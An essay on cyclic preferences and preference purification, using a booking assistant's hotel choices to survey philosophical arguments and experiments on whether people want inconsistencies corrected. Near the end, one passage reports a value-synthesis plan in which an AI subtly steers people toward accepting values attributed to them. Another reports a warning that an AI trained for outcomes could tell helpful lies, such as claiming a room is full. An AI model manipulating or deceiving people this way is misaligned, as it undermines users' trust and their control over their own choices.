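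Asking for approval prevents purchases the user doesn't want, but it may not stop a money pump, because the user wants every step. If the assistant shows only the switch on offer, the traveller may approve C, then B, then A, paying $5 each time. To stop the loss, the request would have to show the whole series: "This is your third change. It takes you back to your original room, and you will have paid $15 in fees."

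## Does repair impose values the person never held?

An assistant that adopts the ranking A, B, C will book A when only A and C have rooms, although the traveller chose C in six of ten such cases. Its developer could say that the traveller really prefers A and chose C by mistake. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the term "preference purification" for reconstructing the preferences a person would have had without reasoning errors and treating them as the person's real preferences. Critics think these real preferences often don't exist.

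### The rational agent inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that purification depends on a false picture of the mind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Purification treats a choice as a mistake if the person would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control.
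2. The preferences that remain once the mistakes are gone must be consistent, or nobody could use them to decide what is best for the person.
3. They must also be the person's own judgements. Someone who only wanted to make people healthier or richer could do so directly, without working out what they would prefer.
4. Everyone must therefore have a capacity to reason their way to consistent preferences, even if their choices never show it. Infante and colleagues call this capacity the inner rational agent.
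5. Psychologists have no evidence of such a capacity. They explain consistent and inconsistent choices by the same processes, such as what a person happens to be paying attention to.

Critics argue that economists' method only makes sense if a perfect reasoner is trapped inside each person, though economists do not literally believe this.

In one example, a man called Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. To find his purified preference, we have to imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But nobody knows how to calculate from those facts which matters more. If no such calculation exists, SuperReasoner will still feel drawn to whichever is more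 prominent, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So even with perfect reasoning, he may choose just as Joe does.

One could insist that a rational person must settle on cake or fruit. SuperReasoner would then have to make up a preference, perhaps arbitrarily, that we could not discover by studying Joe.

Inconsistency doesn't show which choice is the mistake. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while others who could choose between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. The gap looks unreasonable, but $7.12 could be too high or $3.12 too low.

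Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy the same electricity on a more expensive tariff have probably made a mistake, because nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Paying $15 to get back the same room at A is a similar case. But there is no such standard for how many minutes of walking a better room is worth, so the argument for stopping the money pump does not justify ranking A above C.

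### Can purification do without the inner agent?

Hausman replies that it can. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts show that Joe would prefer fruit if he were fully rational, whether or not any part of him has ever worked this out. Joe can confirm or dispute this account of what matters most to him.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answer by adding details to Joe's story. Joe also values life's small pleasures and thinks people can be too rigid about their resolutions. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had been hungry in the cafeteria with only enough money for fruit, he might have regretted not bringing more. Hausman has to treat Joe's judgment at the mirror as authoritative and his choice at the counter as a mistake. Asking Joe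 which reflects his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

Hausman also suggests testing people's preferences in settings that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues point out that choosing between two options and putting a price on each both look unbiased, yet they can produce opposite rankings. They add that Hausman has not said which features of Joe's mind count as his aims and which count as flaws. Their objection seems right in the cake case, although Hausman's method could still work for someone whose regrets are consistent.

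A different defence makes no claims about hidden reasoning. It defines purified preferences as those of an imaginary version of the person whose beliefs, intentions and preferences are consistent with one another, and who is otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. It doesn't matter how this version became consistent, whether because a friend pointed out the contradictions or in some other way.

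This answers the psychological objection, but there may be more than one closest consistent version. Joe could resolve the clash between his concern for health and his plan to eat cake by giving up either one. The traveller could reverse any one of the three preferences, which would give the ranking A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. Counting choices breaks the tie in favour of the nearest ordering, but the traveller may care a great deal about a preference that wins only six times in ten. Evidence about what is good for the traveller could break the tie instead. If the traveller has a bad knee, that evidence would favour keeping C above A, the preference that the nearest ordering reverses.

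It is also unclear why the real traveller should care what an imaginary one prefers. Hausman's view of welfare offers an answer. He treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people, not as what makes it good. If hotels can be ranked by how good they are for the traveller, cyclic preferences cannot all match that ranking, and the preferences of a consistent version of the traveller might be better evidence of it. But this supports a weaker claim than purification usually makes. The assistant could say that A is probably better for the traveller, but not that the traveller prefers it. It also wouldn't follow that the assistant should book A, since the traveller might see the booking and pay $5 to move to C.

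### Desires without a full ranking

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, asks whether purified preferences are actual or hypothetical. If they are actual, people who choose inconsistently must be acting against their own better judgement every time, which is hard to believe. If they are hypothetical, they may have nothing to do with what the person wants now. Someone who already knew everything in print might have no desire to read, but that is irrelevant to whether we should give a curious person a book.

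Thoma avoids this problem by starting from more basic desires about what the options are like, such as how tasty, healthy or cheap a snack is. People combine these desires into a preference when they have to choose, and they can make mistakes in doing so. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth might pass over a mince pie because they don't know it is meat-free. Correcting that choice serves the person's own desires.

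But desires can be vague and may not settle how to trade taste against cost. In such cases, Thoma argues, a complete ranking imposes "precision where there is none". The traveller wants a good room and a short walk. If those desires don't determine how much farther the traveller would walk for a better room, then the ranking A, B, C is more precise than the traveller's desires.

For this reason, Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel's rule, because it leaves X and Y unranked without treating either choice as a mistake. But if a traveller always follows the cycle when choosing between two hotels, the rule keeps all three preferences. On Thoma's reading, A would then serve the traveller's desires better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Anyone who thinks "serves desires better" must be transitive has to give up one of the three, and the rule doesn't determine which.

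Thoma also leaves one worry unresolved. Some people defer to others' choices, even choices that serve bad aims, out of respect for their right to run their own lives. It isn't obvious why that respect should stop when someone chooses a bad way to pursue a good aim.

### Protecting opportunities instead

Sugden would not rank the hotels for the traveller. Under his opportunity criterion, a person is better off whenever they gain options without losing any they already had. The criterion doesn't require consistent preferences, because it doesn't depend on what the person will do with the options.

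Suppose the assistant can book a refundable or a non-refundable room at A for the same price. The refundable room leaves the traveller free to move to B or C, so the assistant should book it. If the refundable room costs $10 more, the traveller gains that flexibility but has $10 less to spend on other things. Neither set of options then contains the other, so the criterion can't rank the two rooms. Thoma objects that this criterion is not clearly more useful than Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which is also incomplete but can at least rank some of the hotels.

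The criterion suits people who make their own choices. An offer to switch from A to C for $5 gives the traveller another option, which they can decline. If the assistant accepts every such offer, the traveller loses $15 without having used any of those opportunities themselves. Keeping options open is a good rule while the assistant waits for instructions, but it eventually has to choose a room and book it.

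Infante and colleagues similarly suggest that, if government officials are seen as citizens' agents, citizens who know that their choices depend on context might still want officials to respect those choices. Some travellers might want the same from an assistant, but others might not.

### A slip, an open question or a settled cycle

To get the ranking A, B, C, the assistant has to overrule the traveller's choice of C over A. Whether this imposes a value the traveller never held depends on why they made that choice.

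The traveller's preference for C over A may have been a slip. Thoma describes a test from Bernheim's later work that counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misread the options, given the information they had, and would otherwise have chosen differently. Suppose the page said that A was a 12-minute walk from the station, but the traveller read 20. If they would have taken A had they read the page correctly, booking A gives them what they wanted. If they would have taken C anyway, their choice stands. The nearest-ordering method checks neither condition. It reverses the preference for C over A because that preference has the narrowest margin, but the misreading could equally have been in the choices between B and C. Correcting those would give the order C, A, B.

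Or the traveller may have no settled view about how much walking a better room is worth. Infante and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the statistician Leonard Savage found that his preferences broke his own theory of rational choice. He preferred a sure $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Savage then described all four options as draws from 100 numbered tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took, so only the other 11 mattered. Both choices therefore depended on whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He decided he would not, changed his second choice, and felt he had corrected an error.

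Infante and colleagues reply that Savage had considered a third choice and trusted it more than the other two. There was nothing wrong with that, but another person might have trusted a different one. In the same way, a traveller who sees all three hotels together might settle on A and come to regard choosing C over A as a mistake, while a question about tired feet might have led them to C. Either answer would be a real preference from then on, but not one the traveller already held. If the assistant settles the matter alone, it makes a rule for booking rooms without the traveller forming a new preference.

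Such a rule can still be legitimate. The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent survey answers. They propose fitting a model to the answers and then removing what they regard as biases. Infante and colleagues don't object to the doctor using such a model, as long as nobody claims that it reveals what the patient really wanted. They call this "regularisation" and compare it to an economist's practice of assigning one home address to people who have two. Using the nearest ordering is easy to defend on these terms when the traveller's phone is off. The assistant should then tell the traveller that it treated the past bookings as if they followed the order A, B, C, and let the traveller change the rule.

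### When the person stands by the cycle

Repair is hardest to justify if the traveller has thought about all three preferences and still holds them. Two well-known cases suggest that a sensible person could do the same.

Quinn's self-torturer keeps taking money for increases in pain too small to feel, and ends up in so much pain that they would return all the money to escape it. Quinn did not think the person had to be confused about any of these comparisons. He advised choosing a sensible stopping point in advance and sticking to it.

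A common reply is that the steps cannot all be harmless if together they lead from comfort to agony. Two levels of pain may feel the same side by side and still differ, which the person could discover by comparing each with a third. On this view, the person undercounts the pain at each step and should correct that. The reply is somewhat persuasive about a traveller who ignores a few minutes of walking, but not about one who has already weighed them.

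Larry Temkin, another philosopher, gives an example that doesn't depend on differences too small to notice. Most people would rather suffer a severe pain for two years than a slightly milder one for several times as long. They would choose the same way at each lower level of pain, down to a barely noticeable ache that lasts for an enormously long life. Yet most people would choose that ache over the two years of severe pain. Temkin suggests that all these judgements could be right, because length matters most when the pains are similar and intensity matters most when one is severe and the other slight. The traveller could defend the cycle in the same way, since the room matters most between neighbouring hotels and the walk matters most between A and C.

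The philosopher John Broome holds that "better than" cannot logically form a cycle. It is a comparative, like "taller than", so if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Hausman agrees, and treats a preference as a judgement about which option is better overall. Temkin replies that an option's value, unlike a person's height, may depend on what it is compared with. Other critics distrust our intuitions about Temkin's example, which involves pains that last for millions of years. That worry is fair, but it doesn't apply to a 12-minute walk.

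Even if Broome is right that the traveller ought to give up one of the three preferences, it doesn't follow that the traveller already prefers A to C, or that the preference for C over A is the one to give up. An assistant that books A on those grounds is acting on a view that the traveller doesn't hold, though it may be a better one.

### Corrected values as a target for AI

Some AI safety researchers hope to do something like this for everything a person cares about. One plan starts from partial preferences, the simple comparisons people make in their heads, such as preferring to be rich rather than poor, all else equal. An AI system would estimate how strongly the person holds each preference, group similar ones, extend them to unfamiliar situations and add them up into a single utility function. The person's views about their own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, would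 raise or lower the weight each preference gets.

Adding up weighted preferences removes every cycle automatically. Suppose the assistant gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the room, and 0, 1 and 2 for the walk:

| Weight on the room | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | A, B, C |
| 40% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | C, B, A |

A modest change in the weight reverses the whole ranking. No fixed weight reproduces the traveller's choices, because they give the walk more weight when comparing A with C than when comparing adjacent options.

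The plan openly aims for an adequate result, not a uniquely correct one. The synthesis can be carried out in many ways, and the hope is that all of them would avoid disasters, because people's strongest preferences rule disasters out. That standard is sensible for a system that might reshape the world, but it doesn't help with the traveller's booking, since none of the three hotels would be a disaster.

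The main reason for wanting a utility function is that it seems more likely than other kinds of preference to stay the same when an AI system modifies itself, which also has little to do with the person. People's views about the synthesis can influence it, but the method still makes those views part of a single function, even if people object to the method. The plan's author recognised that many people would reject whatever values a machine attributed to them, and suggested that a safe enough system might subtly steer them towards accepting the result. A reader replied that discovering this would make people trust the system less. The steering would also make the synthesis impossible to check, because a person's agreement would no longer be evidence that it was right.

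In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target and propose that AI systems follow standards for their role, negotiated among everyone the systems affect. Travellers, hotels and regulators might agree, for instance, that a booking assistant must never pay to return to a room it has given up. That rule would stop the money pump without attributing any ranking to the traveller, but it would not determine whether the assistant should book A or C.

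Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should serve what people aspire to rather than the preferences they reveal. For example, users say they want accurate answers but give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. The paper is about the combined preferences of many people, not one person's cyclic preferences. They propose that AI systems should above all be competent, within firm limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever the majority prefers.

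A general rule of following people's aspirations would raise the problem of Joe at the mirror, because someone has to decide which of his moods expresses his aspirations. Kazeev and Phan partly avoid this by requiring only things that can be checked against an outside standard. Where no such standard makes one side right, they leave the trade-off to people's own values. The choice between a better room and a shorter walk is clearly a trade-off of this kind, so their position doesn't support overruling C.

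Kazeev and Phan also warn of a "paternalism loophole", in which an AI system trained only for good outcomes will learn to tell people helpful lies. An assistant convinced that A is best could keep the traveller at A by falsely saying that C is full. They therefore treat honesty as a limit that no benefit can outweigh. The same limit should stop an assistant from telling the traveller "you really prefer A" when it has only applied a rule.

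### Is following the choices neutral?

If the traveller's preferences are cyclic, an assistant that simply does what the traveller would do lets whoever orders the offers determine the choice, even though it avoids the risk of imposing the developer's values through repair.

Suppose the traveller has no booking yet, and the assistant works down a list of the three hotels. It compares the first two, keeps the one the traveller prefers, and compares that with the third. If the list runs A, B, C, then A beats B and C beats A, so C wins. If it runs B, C, A, then B beats C and A beats B, so A wins. The last hotel wins in every order, because the winner of the first comparison always loses to the remaining hotel. A booking site could therefore sell the last place on the list to the highest bidder and determine which hotel is chosen, even though the assistant follows the traveller's preference at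 each step.

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging", give the example of a cafeteria director who has to put something at the front of the counter, which will affect what people eat. They conclude that the director should arrange the food to make customers better off by the customers' own judgement. Infante and colleagues object that this works only if that judgement doesn't also depend on the arrangement, which Sunstein and Thaler assume but never defend. The director must choose some arrangement, but that does not show that customers have a true preference that the arrangement could serve.

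The assistant could instead shuffle the list before comparing the hotels. Each hotel would then come last a third of the time, so no seller could gain by paying for a position. Shuffling gives the same result as the maximal lottery when all three preferences are equally strong. It is fair to the hotels, but it ignores the traveller's 8-to-2 preference for A over B, so the assistant would still be deciding what should count.

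A fixed ranking also protects the traveller from the order of the list, since A wins wherever it appears. This gives the developer the influence the site had, but the traveller can read the ranking and object to it before the assistant books anything, whereas the order of the list can change with every search.

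## Do people want their inconsistencies corrected?

If the traveller would correct the cycle, as Savage corrected his own conflicting choices, the assistant has a good reason to point it out. To test whether people do this, experimenters have shown them their own inconsistent choices and let them respond.

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon had business executives make some choices and read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory. He then discussed the principles with them for about half an hour and let them revise their choices. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports that most choices followed the principles either at the start or after the discussion. Later experimenters worried that MacCrimmon had unintentionally steered the executives. In 1969, Tversky found that students who had chosen in cycles endorsed transitivity once he pointed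 the cycles out.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Savage's, then written arguments for and against his principle that outcomes common to both options shouldn't matter. Few people changed their choices. Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test with 147 people and real payments in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (2024), and violations again persisted after people had read Savage's argument. But Savage's principle is a form of independence, and people who reject it may still accept transitivity.

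### Choosing the rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students, which principles they accepted before showing them any conflict. The experiment had three steps:

1. People saw a series of rules and decided whether to let each one choose for them or to choose for themselves. Under transitivity, anyone who took A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. 83% accepted this rule, while 11% accepted its reverse, which would give them C over A.
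2. They chose between lotteries that had produced violations in earlier studies. Of those who had accepted transitivity, 43% broke it at least once.
3. They saw each broken rule next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone.

Any of these decisions could determine what a person was paid. The conflicts ended as follows:

| Rule the person had accepted and broken | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Made other changes |
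|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Removing an unchosen option changes nothing | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Reverse of transitivity | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |

A traveller who books hotel A when A, B and C all have rooms, but books C when only B is full, breaks the rule that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice.

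These figures suggest that most people who break transitivity want to correct their choices, but they come from only 41 conflicts and leave out anyone who had not accepted the rule. Someone who stands by one particular cycle would probably accept neither transitivity nor its reverse, since each rule applies to every choice, and Nielsen and Rehbeck never asked people who accepted neither rule to reconsider.

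### Ranking a circle of investments

Benjamin and colleagues tested both cycles and framing. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and 237 of them came back for a second session two to four weeks later. When a student's choices formed a cycle, the researchers showed the options on screen and asked whether the student wanted to rank them. The student could decline by ticking a box marked "I do not want to rank these options!"

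Students who attended both sessions gave a ranking in 73% of these cases. Those who declined most often did so because they didn't know which option they preferred (46% of refusals). Only 15% of refusals were because the options seemed equally good. Cycles fell from 38% of the possible cases at the start of the first session to 5% at the end of the second.

The result is less decisive than it looks. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so anyone who agreed to rank the options became consistent, whether they had discovered a mistake or just filled in the form. The improvement also faded between sessions. Out of a possible three cycles, students averaged 1.1 at the start of the first session and 0.1 at the end, but 0.8 when they returned.

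Before making any choices, the students also read about a game-show winner who preferred the first of three prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. About 54% said they could imagine having cyclic preferences like these.

### Do people correct framing effects?

The students also saw the same investments presented in different ways. One screen might show a gamble in two stages, while another gave only the final chances. When a student's choices differed, the program displayed both screens together, with a question about whether it made sense to choose differently. Students made their choices match 46% of the time. By the end of the second session, the share of inconsistent pairs had fallen from 22% to 8%.

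One kind of inconsistency did not decline. In about 14% of cases, both at the start and at the end, students took a different amount of risk after turning down a safe investment than when they faced the same gamble without having had that option. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that this behavior may reflect a real preference for some people. When students kept two different choices, they most often explained that the situations were different enough to justify it (57%).

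These frames changed how the screen laid out a gamble, so they aren't much like describing hotels X and Y by their satisfied or dissatisfied guests. Two earlier studies were closer because they described a risky choice in terms of lives saved, lives lost, or both. When people saw both descriptions, the share choosing the risky option was between the shares for each description alone. But neither study asked the same person about each version, so we can't tell from them how anyone would resolve a conflict between their own answers.

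### Were people just trying to please the experimenter?

People might revise because they think the experimenter wants them to, or because they don't want to look inconsistent, so the studies included checks for this. Nielsen and Rehbeck's reverse rules had the same format and apparent authority as the standard ones, but few people chose them. Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that already matched, and the students changed only 1.9% of them. When students revised an inconsistent pair, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake, and 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. They said they were doing what the experimenters wanted only about 1% of the time, though people may not admit to that.

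Other details leave room for doubt. The message told Cornell students they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. Benjamin and colleagues later recommended "and" instead, because "but" hints at an error. They also had no check for cycles like the one for matching pairs, so the wish to look consistent could explain more of the rankings.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested the independence rule with 500 people online. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its reverse just as often. Either inattention or a readiness to follow whatever rule is on the screen could explain this. People with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while people with above-average scores did each about equally often.

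Asking people to choose again without mentioning a principle gives them less of a hint. When Breig and Feldman did this with 25 risky choices, people's revisions moved their choices closer to expected utility, but only about a quarter of the way to full consistency. So people correct some of their inconsistencies even when nobody points out a conflict.

If revision uncovers settled preferences, people should also reach the same final choices each time they revise. Among the Cornell students who came back for a second session, 68% of initial choices and 72% of final choices matched across the two sessions. That is some evidence of settled preferences, but the increase is small compared with the fall in cycles, so much of the new consistency may have lasted only for that session.

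### Two newer tests disagree

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory data, giving each person equal weight and comparing each rule with its reverse. People were reliably more willing to change their choices to fit the standard rule than its reverse for only two rules, transitivity and the rule that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice.

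Bayle and colleagues then tested the second of these rules on 451 people online. On average, people who had accepted and broken the rule removed 21% of their violations by changing their choices, compared with 7% for the reverse rule. In the original laboratory data, these figures were 71% and 17%. Both studies found more correction for the rule than for its reverse, but the online participants left most violations in place, so the share of people who want a correction seems to depend heavily on the setting.

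Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that absurd reverse rules had made the standard rules look better. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, they left out the reverse rules, called each remaining rule a "choice assistant", and used gambles where avoiding regret gave people a reason to break the rules. They also let all 237 participants reconsider every relevant choice, whether or not it conflicted with a rule.

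This time, 68% accepted transitivity and 28% broke it. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if they ended up rejecting it and still breaking it. Across four rules, about 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. Intentional violations also significantly outnumbered mistakes for transitivity alone.

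Calling all of these violations "intentional" may be too strong. Someone who declined the choice assistant at the start and then changed nothing would count as breaking the rule on purpose, even if they just preferred to make their own decisions or wanted to finish. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method has the opposite bias, because it starts with people who have already accepted the rule. The traveller's regret at missing a better room could make them more like Herweg and colleagues' participants, so the assistant shouldn't assume they will welcome a correction.

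### How analysts and advisers handle conflicting answers

Decision analysts have long asked people to revise inconsistent judgements. In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, a person compares options in pairs and says how many times better one is than the other. If A is twice as good as B and B is three times as good as C, then A should be six times as good as C. A consistency ratio measures how far the answers depart from this pattern, and analysts ask the person to revise them if the ratio is above 0.1.

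For three options, the calculation is short. Multiply the judgements around the circle and call the cube root of the result t. Then:

consistency ratio = (t + 1/t − 2) / (2 × 0.58)

The 0.58 is the average inconsistency of random judgements, so a ratio of 0.1 means a tenth of that average. If the assistant treats the odds in the traveller's record, which multiply to 14 around the circle, as judgements of this kind, then t is about 2.4 and the ratio is about 0.7, well above the limit.

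But the ratio measures the size of a numerical mismatch, not whether the preferences form a cycle. If each hotel were only 1.2 times as good as the next, the ratio would be about 0.03 and the cycle would pass. Someone who put A at three times B, B at three times C, and A at only twice C would get a ratio of 0.22 and be asked to revise, even though their ranking is consistent. The ratio also can't show which judgement is wrong. The traveller could bring it to zero by changing any one of the three, for instance by saying that A is over nine times as good as C.

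Financial regulators expect automated advisers to notice conflicting answers. In 2017, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission suggested that they could alert clients to answers that seem inconsistent and invite them to reconsider, or flag the answers for someone at the firm to follow up. In its suitability guidelines, the European Securities and Markets Authority tells firms to look for contradictions in what clients say, such as wanting little risk but having ambitious investment goals, and to contact clients about any that matter.

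Both regulators favour going back to the client over silently choosing one of the answers. They are concerned with conflicting facts and goals, not cycles, but a booking assistant could similarly point out that the traveller's choices conflict without implying that any particular one is a mistake.

### What does a question cost?

Asking takes time, and tired people give worse answers. The Cornell students spent about an hour on each session's survey. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 40% at the last, though the difference could be due to chance. In a version that charged people $1 to choose for themselves, they faced more conflicts, and the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%.

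Repeating a question can also make it harder to tell why someone's answer changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, repeating six of the cases within and across sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when it involved more trade-offs. Some people relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They might have been getting tired, in which case an AI system should perhaps trust their earlier answers, or they might have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should trust the later ones.

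Keswani and colleagues suggest that for people who weigh many factors each time they decide, an AI system could follow their current preferences while pointing out their inconsistencies, but they did not test this. In their study, only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions.

Benjamin and colleagues consider their procedure too long for ordinary financial advice. They suggest that a shorter version could impose transitivity, since nearly all the students ended up with transitive choices. But the students chose their own rankings, and the traveller might not choose the ranking A, B, C.

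Asking one question about one booking takes much less time. Suppose getting the preferred hotel is worth $5 to the traveller, and only A and C have rooms. Based on the record, the assistant's best guess is C, which would be right six times in ten. A reliable answer would improve the booking in the other four, for an average gain of $2. If the traveller values time at $20 an hour, the question is worth asking if it takes less than six minutes. Between A and B, where the best guess is right eight times in ten, the average gain is only $1, so the question should take less than three minutes.

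Asking helps only if the answer reflects what the traveller wants on this trip rather than how the question was worded. Asking why the traveller chose a hotel may be more useful than asking which hotel they want, because the reason can also apply to later trips. For example, if the traveller says that a bad knee makes the walk difficult, the assistant can take that into account on future trips until the knee heals.
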